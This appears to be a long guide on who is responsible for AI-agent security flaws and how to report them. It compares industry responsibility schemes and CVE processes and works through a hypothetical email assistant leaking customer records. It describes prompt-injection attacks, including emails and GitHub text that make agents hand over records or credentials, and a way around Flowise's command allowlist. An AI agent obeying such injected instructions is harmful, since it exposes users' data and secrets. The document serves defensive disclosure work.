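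The Agent Owner role also seems to conflict with CoSAI's levels, which give vendors a growing share of accountability as agents become more independent, but "accountability" may mean something different in each scheme. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) defines accountability much as CoSAI does, and separates it from liability, which concerns who bears the cost. Under that definition, the travel firm can answer to its customers for the leak while the assistant's maker answers to the firm for a missing safeguard. The Agent Owner role is more useful for describing the firm's accountability to its customers, and CoSAI's table is more useful for describing the maker's accountability to the firm.

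### The Frontier Model Forum's five kinds of actor

The Frontier Model Forum, in its brief of 3 June 2026, calls agent security a shared responsibility and describes five kinds of actor. Model developers have continuing work to do against prompt injection. Deployers can restrict permissions, isolate the agent, check what goes in and out, and keep logs. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much to trust it with. Third parties, such as shops whose websites agents visit, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. The brief defines tool and harness providers, which supply parts for others to build into agents, but gives them no duties. (A harness is the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and tools.)

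Most of this is advice. The forum writes that developers "can" assess the likely uses of their models and that deployers "can" draw on established controls, so a finder couldn't use the brief to show that a company had broken a commitment. The forum's members make models, so they have an interest in describing security as everyone's job. But they don't deny their own part, and unlike AWS's page on Bedrock, the brief lists prompt injection among the developers' problems.

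The brief separates controls by how predictable they are. The model and the harness can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Limits on files, network connections and tools behave the same way every time, and they determine how much damage a successful injection can do. The forum recommends placing these limits where nothing the model reads can override them.

It gives the example of CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program before the agent acts on it. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about how it may be used. If the travel firm's assistant had worked this way, a rule could have stopped customer records from going to an address that came from a stranger's email, however the model interpreted the instructions.

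### The schemes side by side

The table shows who holds each duty for a finished product like the travel firm's, except in the Amazon row, where the "customer" is the company that builds on Bedrock. "Empty" means the scheme assigns the duty to nobody.

| Scheme | Injected text | Tool descriptions | Excessive permissions | Outgoing data | Notice to those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Provider, through filters in the platform and the application | Provider, as part of inspecting plugins and connectors | Customer | Customer, as part of protecting its data | Empty |
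| AWS | Customer | Customer, by default | Customer | Customer, by default | Empty; the customer handles its own incidents |
| CoSAI | Application developer for retrieved text; model provider for the model's susceptibility | No separate entry; application developer or framework provider | Application developer and deploying organisation | Application developer, with checks by whoever serves the model | Empty; the deploying organisation keeps incident procedures |
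| Cloud Security Alliance | Agent Owner, for what the agent does with it | Agent Owner, for what the agent does with them | Agent Owner, for what the agent does with them | Agent Owner | Not in the alliance's summary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Model developer and deployer | Empty; some developers vet tools | Deployer and user | Deployer | Empty |

The schemes are most alike on permissions. Each makes the organisation that deploys the agent, or the builder in Amazon's case, at least partly responsible for them. A travel firm that gave an assistant access to 12,000 records would find little support in any of the schemes for blaming only its suppliers.

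The responsibility models differ most on who must deal with injected text. Amazon gives the application's builder all of the responsibility, while CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum give the model's maker a share. The evidence supports giving the maker a share, because the choice of model made the largest difference in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests and a builder can't retrain a model that it rents.

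No scheme gives a duty to the makers of independent tools. The schemes that cover tool descriptions make someone else responsible for catching problems in them. This may be realistic about attackers, who would ignore such duties, but it also excuses honest toolmakers. A scheme could reasonably have required the maker of the travel firm's connector to offer limited access, warn buyers about broad logins and publish an address for security reports.

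The notice column has the fewest entries. Under CoSAI's scheme, users should report anomalies, model providers should publish vulnerabilities, and platform providers should notify others of incidents on their platforms, but none of these duties requires anyone to write to the 12,000 customers.

### Whether the conditions for cloud tables still hold

Shared responsibility worked tolerably well in cloud computing because it usually involved two parties, they had a contract, technology enforced the boundary between them, and the components behaved predictably. AI agents weaken each of these conditions.

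The number of parties is the easiest problem to handle, and CoSAI's eight roles are a serious attempt at it. Contracts are harder. The travel firm has a contract with the assistant's maker, which has one with the model vendor, but the connector may be free software that an employee found online, under a licence with no guarantees. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers send users to directories of vetted tools but still let users and companies add their own. Each added tool can bring in a company or volunteer that the assistant's maker has never heard of and that hasn't agreed to any division of duties.

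The boundary between parties is also weaker, because text crosses it as part of an agent's normal work. The outsider's words led to a valid request to the connector, so the layer where the damage appeared is weak evidence of which party could have prevented it. The forum notes that a compromised tool can be dangerous both as a program and as a source of injected text, so even one faulty part may need repairs from different companies.

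Unpredictable models also make it hard to decide when a party has failed in its duty. If the travel firm was supposed to restrict a login to 50 records and the login reached 12,000, the firm failed. If a model vendor was supposed to make its model resist injection and the model followed one attack in a hundred, it is unclear whether the vendor failed, because every model follows some attacks. None of the five schemes sets a maximum acceptable failure rate. CoSAI asks model providers for documents such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and reports of adversarial testing, but a vendor could supply all of them for a model that follows half of the attacks it meets.

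This is a reason to apply the strictest duties to controls that customers can check. A customer can verify that a login gives only limited access, that an outgoing filter is on and that a changed tool description triggers an alert. For the model itself, a duty to publish the results of a standard test would be more practical than a duty to prevent prompt injection, because buyers could compare models before choosing a product.

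The arrangements for cloud services also left out bystanders, such as the people whose details Capital One stored. Agents add the problem that nobody can list the bystanders in advance, because their number and identity depend on what the agent happens to reach during an attack. The travel firm can name its customers, but it would have much more trouble finding the travelling companions named in the bookings.

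### Settling ownership before an incident

Even an imperfect table is useful, because companies can agree on duties more calmly before a leak than after one. In a post introducing its framework, CoSAI (2026) imagines a financial firm whose agent negotiates with suppliers and accepts terms that the firm never authorised. The platform's maker is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the limits on what the agent can agree to, and the firm for setting the business rules and deciding when a person must step in. If they first discuss these duties during the legal review, the contract with the supplier already exists, and each company has a reason to give a different account of what was arranged.

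CoSAI proposes a timetable for assigning duties early. In the first 30 days, an organisation lists its AI systems and suppliers and looks for duties that nobody owns. Over the next 90 days, it adds the assignments to its contracts and rehearses an incident. Looking for unowned duties would probably have helped the travel firm most, because someone would have had to write down who decided to let an email assistant read every customer record.

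SiliconANGLE's analysis identifies the easily missed duty of deciding when the business can safely resume. An agent may have changed records, sent messages and approved payments before anyone stopped it. Restoring a backup doesn't show which of those actions were legitimate, and undoing all of them may destroy real work. The supplier can repair its product, but only the business knows which records and payments are genuine.

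CoSAI lists faster responses from suppliers and less blame-shifting among them as benefits of its framework. These are plausible but unproven, because CoSAI gives no measurements from organisations that have used it. CoSAI also suggests giving the document to a language model along with questions about an incident, and its sample instructions tell the model never to leave accountability ambiguous. The framework doesn't say who is responsible for a connector written by an independent author, so a model following that instruction would have to name someone anyway. It would be more accurate to leave that cell of the responsibility table empty until the parties had agreed on an owner.

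A finder can still cite these schemes in a report. Opening with "CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections" is better than opening with a general complaint, and it may help a security team decide who should handle the report. But the citation is an argument about good practice. CoSAI says its paper doesn't necessarily represent the views of all its members, and publishing the paper didn't commit any framework maker or model vendor to the duties it describes.

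CoSAI also states that its framework sets no consequences for failures of accountability, and leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. It advises organisations to cover consequences in their contracts with suppliers. The travel firm could require the assistant's maker to support a separate login, report injection flaws within a fixed number of days of learning of them, and pay part of the cost of a leak. The firm could not get such promises from the developer of a connector that an employee had downloaded for free.

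## Deciding where to send the report

The responsibility schemes can support an argument about who should act, but none of them specifies where to send a report. To work that out, a finder can reproduce the flaw, then swap one component at a time to see which change stops the attack. The finder can then read what each company accepts as a report, choose a first recipient, and decide who else needs to know and when.

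### Swapping one component at a time

Suppose an independent researcher finds part of the stolen customer list on a file-sharing site and traces it to the travel firm's email assistant. She opens a trial account with the assistant's maker, connects the trial assistant to a database of 12,000 invented records and sends it an email like the attacker's. Repeating the attack on the travel firm's own account would expose the real customers again.

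Many companies' rules would also forbid that. The most recent official guidance on such rules is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 15 July with the NSA and partner organisations in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It is written for companies that receive reports, but a finder can use it to judge what to expect from them. CISA wants companies to allow a wide range of tests, with only as much exploitation as it takes to confirm a flaw. Under the guidance, companies may prohibit actions such as copying data and repeatedly accessing a system.

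A model may follow an injected instruction on one run and not on the next, so one failed attempt after swapping a part proves little. If an attack works 10% of the time, ten attempts will all fail 35% of the time. It takes 29 attempts to bring the chance that they all fail below 5%, or six if the attack works 40% of the time.

The researcher runs each version 40 times and counts the runs in which other customers' records leave the account. The results are invented.

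| Change | Thefts in 40 runs | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | The attack is reproducible |
| Another model, same email | 2 | The choice of model matters, or the email suits the old model |
| Another model, email rewritten for it | 11 | Attackers can fool both models |
| Another connector to the same database | 17 | The connector is not the cause |
| A login that reaches only 50 records | 15 | The theft still works but takes at most 50 records |
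| A check that releases only the sender's own bookings | 0 | This check stops the attack |

Without the rewritten email, the researcher would have blamed the model and written to the wrong company. Attackers often tune their text to one model, so switching models can stop the old email from working without making the agent safe.

The check in the last row was a small program she placed between the assistant and the connector. The assistant's maker could build the same check into its product, so it is the natural company to ask for a lasting fix. The travel firm can set up the narrower login today.

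She could not swap the framework because it runs inside an online service that she can't modify. Her report should list the framework as untested so that the assistant's maker, which can test it, knows to do so. Finders will often be unable to swap a part, since many products also don't let users change the model. They can build a rough copy of the product from the same model and connector, but a result from a copy is weaker evidence about the product.

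### What companies accept as a security report

A company that wants reports usually publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and where to send reports. CISA also recommends putting contact details in a file named security.txt, kept in a standard place on the company's website. Customer support is a poor substitute, because CISA warns that support staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident. When Khan last emailed Cline before publishing, he received only a ticket number.

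AI companies generally separate security flaws from unwanted model behaviour. A typical example of the latter is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce text its maker has forbidden. The companies have drawn the line in similar places:

- OpenAI, when it opened its reward programme in April 2023, excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the model's text unless they had a verifiable effect on the security of one of its services.
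- Google launched a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. It covers attacks that make a product act against its user or leak the user's data. Google wants complaints about content to go through the feedback tools in the product.
- Anthropic has kept separate channels for flaws in its software and for jailbreaks. In 2024 it also began paying invited researchers for jailbreaks that work across many subjects.
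- Microsoft treated EchoLeak, a prompt injection, as a critical vulnerability in Copilot.

Companies revise these scopes often, so a finder should read the current version on the day of the report. But the common element is harm to someone other than the person typing. If the travel firm's assistant had been Google's or Microsoft's own product, the theft would very probably have counted as a security flaw. A model vendor is much less certain to accept a report about another company's product that runs on its model.

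The wording of the report can therefore decide which team reads it. The same exploit can be accurately described as "The model obeys instructions in emails", which is a known weakness of every model, or as "Any stranger can get the customer list by sending one email", which is a security failure in a particular product.

CVE policymakers have been moving towards a similar position. The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* reports the group's early view that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally doesn't merit an identifier, while one that exposes personal data can.

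The group later drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October record the group's view that the flaws usually lie in the software built around a model and only rarely in the model. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. A finder can cite the group's view, but it doesn't bind any CNA.

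NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the case in more detail. NVIDIA, which publishes both models and frameworks, first asks of any proposed identifier for a model whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee. It then asks whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same kinds of attack. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has sabotaged through its training data, because the sabotaged model is a distinct file that people can track and replace.

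This argument is persuasive about CVE identifiers, because a CVE record is most useful when it lists the affected versions and a version that fixes them, and no vendor can offer a version of its model that ignores every injection. But it is a bad reason not to tell the vendor at all. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests showed that some models resist injection far better than others, and a vendor can use a good attack to improve its next model.

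Existing records fit the application view. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects. The record names GitLab as the affected product and lists the versions that fix the flaw.

### Whom to tell first

When no real data is at risk, the application maker is usually the best company to report to first. It knows which model, framework and connectors its product contains, and it can often add a control without waiting for a supplier. It also has contracts with some of those suppliers and can reach their engineers. But if it repairs its own product and tells nobody, other products that use the same faulty connector stay vulnerable.

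Writing to every company at once avoids that, and no company can complain that it heard late. But if a report goes to five companies without a request addressed to any of them, each may wait for the others to act. Each added recipient also raises the risk of a leak. CISA notes that any party to an embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before publication, can disclose the flaw, even by accident. If each company independently had a 3% chance of leaking, the overall risk would be 3% with one company, 11% with four and 26% with ten.

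A neutral coordinator can manage a case with many vendors. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. It finds the right contacts, runs an online platform where the finder and the vendors can discuss the case, and settles on a publication date. Its long-standing default is to publish 45 days after the first attempt to contact a vendor, whether or not a fix exists, but it can shorten or extend this period.

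CERT/CC has also taken on AI findings that a single company's programme might have rejected. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreak techniques that worked against several companies' chatbots. Anyone reporting them to each company separately would have had to argue each time that they were in scope.

CISA also coordinates disclosures, and considers outside coordinators especially well placed to handle complex cases with many parties. The US government has since added a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the programme's promises overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. It is too early for a finder to build a schedule around it. Using any coordinator also adds a step, which is unnecessary for a simple flaw in one responsive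 maker's product.

When an attacker is taking live data, the finder should tell the deployer first. The travel firm can disconnect the assistant, has the logs and knows whose data it is. But telling deployers protects only those the finder can identify, and if the assistant has 5,000 business customers, writing to all of them would amount to publishing the flaw.

These routes work well together, and a sensible rule is to tell each company once it has something to do. The deployer hears at once if data is leaking, and the application maker hears the same day. Suppliers hear when test results suggest their component is involved or when the maker needs their help. A coordinator gets involved if several companies have to change their products together, or if the maker doesn't answer.

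### When vendors finish at different times

Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring, of CERT/CC, built a model that helps with timing. In *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021), they describe the life of a vulnerability as an ordering of six events:

- the vendor learns of the flaw;
- the vendor has a fix ready;
- users have installed the fix;
- the public learns of the flaw;
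- code that exploits it becomes public;
- attackers use it.

Six events can occur in 720 orders. Only 120 of those are possible, because a vendor can't prepare a fix for a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix before it's ready. Householder and Spring also assume that a vendor learns of the flaw as soon as the public does, and that the public learns of it as soon as exploit code is out. That leaves 70 orders, which they call histories.

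The best of the 70 possible orders is the one in the list, because users are already safe when the flaw becomes public. The vendor learns of the flaw before the public does in 51 of the orders, and has a fix ready before then in 28, but users are protected by then in only 11. These counts are not probabilities, since some orders happen far more often than others, but they show how much can go wrong between a vendor's first email and its customers' safety, and why users may still be at risk after the vendor has a fix.

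A company that runs an online service can install a fix almost as soon as it has one, as happened with EchoLeak. If the flaw is in a connector that people download, each of them has to update it.

When several vendors are involved, each has its own version of the first three events, but they all share the last three. The first company to publish therefore ends the secrecy for everyone. If the assistant's maker announces a fix on day 30 and the connector's maker needs until day 80, attackers have 50 days to use the announcement against the connector. Adding vendors also makes it less likely that all of them will be ready by an agreed date. If four companies each have an 80% chance of meeting the date, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four meet it is 41%.

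Changes to public code can reveal a flaw before the companies involved announce it. In 2017 researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes in Linux's public code and began to guess the reason, so the companies had to publish six days early, on 3 January.

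For an AI agent, this suggests an order for repairs. Companies that run online services can fix them first, because outsiders can't see the code. Makers of open-source frameworks and connectors should release their fixes close to the publication date, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. If one company will be late, the others can still publish and include a workaround for its users, such as a login with fewer permissions.

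A company that fixes its service early should still explain the fix later. CISA opposes silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw and never mentions it. It also warns that a long embargo may not reduce the risk, because attackers can find the flaw themselves.

### Who assigns the CVE identifier

If the supplier of the affected product is a CNA, it normally assigns the CVE identifier. So the finder needs to know which product contains the flaw before requesting an identifier, which is another reason to do the swaps first.

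AI-related CNAs have narrower scopes than their names might suggest. Callahan reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. That would cover a connector Anthropic publishes, but not another company's email assistant that runs on Claude.

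The Cloud Security Alliance is also a CNA now, and it is organising work on coordinating the response to flaws in agents. But its initial scope as a CNA is narrow, as TechInformed notes, and covers only the Alliance's own software tools. Someone who finds a flaw in an unrelated MCP connector can't get an identifier there.

#### When the supplier has no CNA

Many makers of connectors are too small to be CNAs. For them, MITRE, the American non-profit that helps run the CVE Program, operates a CNA of last resort for its part of the system. CISA heads a separate part with its own rules on scope. MITRE prefers the supplier to request the CVE ID. If the supplier refuses or can't be reached, the finder may request it instead, but must identify what is affected, say what kind of flaw it is and state in good faith that it is valid and new.

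A finder can get a CVE number from MITRE before a flaw is made public and give it to the supplier, so that every advisory uses the same number from the first day. MITRE doesn't publish the record while the flaw is still secret. It also doesn't coordinate disclosure, so the finder and the supplier still have to agree on a fix and a date.

The CVE Program has also designed a trial for companies that find flaws in other people's software with their own advanced AI models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets such a company assign identifiers for its findings during an initial six months, subject to three checks:

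1. It must not assign an identifier if the supplier is itself a CNA or if the program's list of partners places that supplier under another CNA.
2. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company must try to work with that CNA first.
3. It must tell the supplier that the supplier can choose a CNA. If the supplier isn't one itself and no CNA has acted after 72 hours, the company can assign the identifier and publish the record.

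Seventy-two hours is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a connector at weekends. But the third check does not permit participants to publish an unrepaired flaw after three days, because they must also follow a documented coordinated disclosure process and avoid exposing flaws before a fix exists. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August, the Board reaffirmed that the trial stays within existing rules and scopes, and asked a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and who gets the credit.

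#### One identifier or several

An exploit of an agent can use several flaws, and the CVE Program's principle is that each independently identifiable vulnerability gets its own identifier. CNAs don't always follow it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September describe records that bundle several flaws under one number, which makes it hard to tell which flaws have been fixed. The Board planned a one-week vote on changing "should" to "must" in the relevant rules. It also planned to draw up penalties for CNAs that don't comply, up to removal from the program.

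Under that principle, the travel-firm case probably produces one identifier, because the flaw that lets a stranger's email trigger lookups of other customers' bookings is in one product, the assistant. If the researcher had found that the connector ignored the limits on a narrow login, that separate flaw in another product would have received its own identifier. The travel firm's choice of a broad login would not get one, because it is one customer's setting.

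A single flaw in a popular connector can also affect many products, and users of every assistant that includes the connector will want to know whether they are exposed. The CVE Program has been testing a way for suppliers to state in a flaw's CVE record whether their products are affected. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* give the example of Microsoft adding its own status to a record about curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) gives the trial dates as April to July 2026.

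The Supplier-ADP trial lets suppliers state whether a flaw in someone else's component affects their own products. Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* illustrates this with a flaw in TPM 2.0, a security chip technology that some Siemens products depend on. Such statements would suit AI agents well, because an assistant can contain a flawed connector and still be safe if it never calls the affected function. However, the trial admits only suppliers that are CNAs, so a small company that makes assistants would have to publish its statement elsewhere.

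#### Disputes

A CNA can decline to assign an identifier, for instance because it assigns them only to flaws above a certain severity. The finder can then file a dispute. If the dispute succeeds, MITRE can assign the identifier even though the product is within the other CNA's scope, but it puts the case in the same queue as ordinary requests. Suppliers can also dispute a record after publication, which MITRE says is more common.

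Some of those disputes are never resolved. In October 2025 the CVE Program's Board discussed whether it is better to have a group with several perspectives make a final decision or to print both sides' views on the record and let readers judge. Printing both views seems more useful for agents, because two companies can each describe their own component accurately and still disagree about which of them should have prevented the attack.

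### Writing for an overloaded security team

The people who read these reports have far more to read than they used to. At an online forum the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July about vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, including many duplicates and well-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Flaws in AI products were a side issue at the forum, but the same teams handle both.

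Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted an average of 174 new CVEs (published flaws) a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that routing is getting harder because AI tools find flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects, where it is unclear who should assign an identifier. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said it can also be hard to find the right engineering team within a company. A report on an agent should therefore name the exact product, version and component at the top, so that it isn't passed from team to team for the first few weeks.

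Speakers also asked for short reports that show how to reproduce the flaw, with a test and a proposed fix where possible. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI models tend to inflate severity when simply asked for a score. They may do better when they rate each CVSS question separately against its definition. The finder should still check the ratings, because an exaggerated score may make a busy team distrust the rest of the report.

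A vendor that acknowledges a report may not fix the flaw soon. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws in other people's software to the maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12% of those reported (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports may have been recent and some may have been false alarms, so these counts don't show how many flaws will stay unpatched. They do suggest that a finder should plan reminders and a workaround from the start.

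### The travel firm's report

The researcher has evidence that someone has already stolen real records, so she starts with the travel firm. The schedule allows 45 days before publication, the period CERT/CC uses, and two to three business days for a company to acknowledge a report, as CISA suggests.

| Date | Recipient | What she sends | What she asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, morning | Travel firm, by phone and then in writing | The location of the list, the likely time of the theft and a few booking numbers as proof | Disconnect the assistant from the customer database today, and keep the logs |
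| Monday 1 March, afternoon | Assistant's maker | The attack email, the test results, the untested parts and a proposed publication date | A check on lookups that is on by default, and a CVE identifier |
| Thursday 4 March | Assistant's maker, through another contact, if it hasn't replied | The same report | An acknowledgement |
| Monday 8 March | The maker's other business customers, through the maker | Advice to give the assistant a narrow login, without details of the attack | Set it up now |
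| Monday 15 March | CERT/CC, if the maker is still silent or denies the flaw | The report and a list of her contacts with the maker | Coordination |
| Thursday 1 April | Model vendor | The wording of the attack and the success rates for its model | Better resistance in later models |
| Thursday 8 April | Connector's maker | A draft of the public advisory | A warning about broad logins in its instructions |
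| Thursday 15 April | The public | The identifier, affected versions, fix and workaround, without the full attack email | Update or apply the workaround |

She doesn't send the customer list to anyone, and she names the travel firm to the other companies only if the firm agrees. The customers should hear from the firm, which knows who they are and may have a legal duty to tell them.

The model vendor gets the report late because a retrained model would not be ready by 15 April, and telling the vendor in March would add one more company that could leak the report. If the vendor also runs a filter that could block the email for all its customers within days, it should get the report on 1 March. The framework maker and the maintainers of MCP get no report unless the assistant's maker traces part of the problem to them.

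Before publication, the researcher should retest the maker's fix with reworded emails. If the fix is nearly ready on 15 April, waiting another week or two is reasonable. But at least one attacker already knows how to exploit the flaw, so secrecy protects the assistant's other customers less than it would if only the researcher had found it. If a second firm loses records in March, she and the maker should publish the workaround that day and leave the technical details for later.

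## When every company says the flaw belongs to another

The travel-firm researcher's schedule allows for the possibility that a maker will deny the flaw. Companies that reject a report usually give one of five reasons: the product behaves as expected, the user approved the action, the attack works only if the attacker already controls something trusted, model behaviour is out of scope, or another layer should have made the check. Each reason is sometimes valid. Two disputes that became public on 15 April 2026 involved most of these reasons.

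### The dispute over local MCP servers

When an MCP server runs on the same computer as the host, the host starts it by running a command from its configuration. The command can be anything the computer can run. The host and server then exchange text over a direct connection called stdio, short for standard input and output.

This is harmless when the person who writes the configuration owns the computer. But some makers of AI products let users of an online service write it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that an outsider could then run commands on the machine behind the service and reach its data and passwords. OX Security's researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher. They first blamed the LangChain code it used, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP software kits, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP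 could be a vector for supply chain*. They ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

Those six services are better evidence than OX's headline figures. Download counts don't measure installations, and the figure of 200,000 servers is extrapolated from about 7,000 public ones that had the stdio connection switched on, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. A server with the connection on is open to this attack only if an outsider can also influence its configuration.

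OX Security asked Anthropic to change the software kits and suggested two ways to do it in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. Developers could list the permitted commands in advance, so that users could choose only from that list. Or the kits could run arbitrary commands only after the developer had switched on a setting whose name made the danger obvious.

Anthropic declined. According to VentureBeat, the only word it put on the record was "expected". Its longer answers come from OX's account of the exchange. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes one in which Anthropic called the design "a secure default". ITPro quotes another in which Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. That reasoning fits a coding assistant that proposes an edit to its own configuration, but not a web service where an outsider enters the command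 and nobody else is asked to approve it.

There is a serious case for Anthropic's design. The connection exists to start programs, so anyone allowed to edit the configuration is by definition allowed to run commands. Limiting which programs it can start would either break the connection or move the attack inside a permitted program.

Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had a list of permitted commands, and OX got around it in a single step. That is a strong argument against such lists. OX and flyingpenguin take it as proof that application makers can't solve the problem by filtering, but it counts just as much against putting a similar list in the software kits, which was one of OX's proposals.

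The argument is much weaker against the warning setting. The setting would have required one line of code from a legitimate developer and made clear to the makers of the affected products what they were about to allow. Some would have switched it on without thinking. Still, the maintainers of the kits look like the least-cost avoiders here, even though the flaw was in the products that let outsiders supply a command.

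### Who repaired it

When OX published, it listed ten products with their own CVE identifiers. Three had a patch, one had a new warning, and OX had only reported the flaw in the other six. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* later listed 12 products. It also lists five CVEs from other people's reports of related flaws, including the one in MCP Inspector.

| Product | Own CVE | What its maker did |
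|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, Bisheng | Yes | Released a fix |
| Flowise | Yes | Released a fix after OX got around its earlier filter |
| DocsGPT | Yes | Fixed its own online service and, according to VentureBeat, released a fix |
| Upsonic | Yes | Added a warning |
| Windsurf, Langchain-Chatchat | Yes | Had not confirmed a fix by 1 May 2026 |
| LettaAI | No | Fixed its own online service; OX still lists the copies that customers run themselves as affected |
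| LangFlow | No | Acknowledged in March a report that OX had sent in January; OX lists all versions as affected |
| The MCP software kits | No | Added advice to use stdio connections with caution |

The makers of individual products therefore fixed the flaw one product at a time. If a company installs the LiteLLM fix and later builds its own product on the same kit, the new product will still have the old default.

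Ownership of the shared code was also debatable. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. That was a month before OX first wrote to Anthropic.

### Coding agents connected to GitHub

On the day OX published, the security engineer Aonan Guan described a different problem in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University had tested three agents that work on code stored on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The agents read text that outsiders write, such as the title of a proposed change, and run in jobs that hold keys and access tokens. Guan planted instructions in such text and got all three agents to reveal those secrets.

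Not every project that uses these agents is exposed. GitHub withholds secrets by default when a proposed change comes from an outsider's copy of the project, but some owners override this setting.

The table combines Guan's account with SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Company | Reward | What it changed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
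| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to its documentation | The agent kept its other tools, so Guan expects a modified attack to work, though he didn't fully test one |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | The agent kept the same tools |
| GitHub | $500 | Announced no specific fix, but said it was looking for ways to restrict access | The exposure itself, which GitHub called a known limitation of its design |

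Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, the original report in The Register, that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory. None of them answered her questions either. The headline's claim that the companies hadn't warned users is slightly too harsh on Anthropic, which changed its documentation in November 2025 to say that the tool was not hardened against prompt injection and that people should use it only on changes they trust. But someone who had installed the tool in September had no reason to read the page again. Anthropic had also rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, which makes the lack of an advisory hard to defend.

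### How good the five reasons are

#### The behaviour is expected

The maintainers of FastMCP, a widely used library for MCP, told OX that stdio starts a program by design, as the standard specifies. If the library blocked this, developers would lose the function they installed it for.

But it matters who expected the behaviour. The engineers who designed stdio did, while a customer whose records were on one of OX's six live services almost certainly did not. Expected behaviour is a good reason to reject a report when the documentation describes the behaviour and the person who triggers it also bears the consequences, as when a developer puts a destructive command in their own configuration. It is a bad reason when a stranger can trigger the behaviour and somebody else suffers.

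A company may also answer that it already knows about the flaw, which mainly affects who gets the reward. Willison (2026) describes an attack that made Claude leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the leak but paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. GitHub also first told Guan that the issue was known, but in that case the exposure remained.

#### The user approved it

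People have to be able to change their own tools, and no company can protect them from every choice. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, told OX that users must click to accept a change to the MCP configuration. OX found related weaknesses in several coding assistants, but in that part of its research only Windsurf received a CVE, because it made the change without requiring a click. The others required at least one, so their makers did not consider the weaknesses vulnerabilities.

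A user's click is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence of informed consent. VentureBeat argues that approval isn't informed if the screen shows a settings change but not that the change will run a program. Guan's attack on Copilot Agent, like the IBM team's attack, relied on hidden text. It required someone in the project to assign the attacker's issue to the agent without seeing the malicious part.

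The user's approval is a fair answer if the screen showed both the action and its effect. Even then, it covers only the risks that the user is entitled to accept. The travel firm's employee might reasonably risk their own files, but they can't consent for 12,000 customers.

#### The attacker must already control a trusted part

The Model Context Protocol security policy excludes reports in which a client or the local server it starts can merely crash or overload the other. Both may run on the same machine with the same rights, so a malicious server can already run any code it likes, and a malicious client already controls the server. The policy also warns that stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning that it doesn't confine the program it starts. Deployers who want a server to have fewer rights must enforce that themselves.

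The policy has sensible exceptions. A report stays in scope if an attacker can reach the faulty code through one of MCP's remote connections, or if the flaw lets a program escape from a sandbox.

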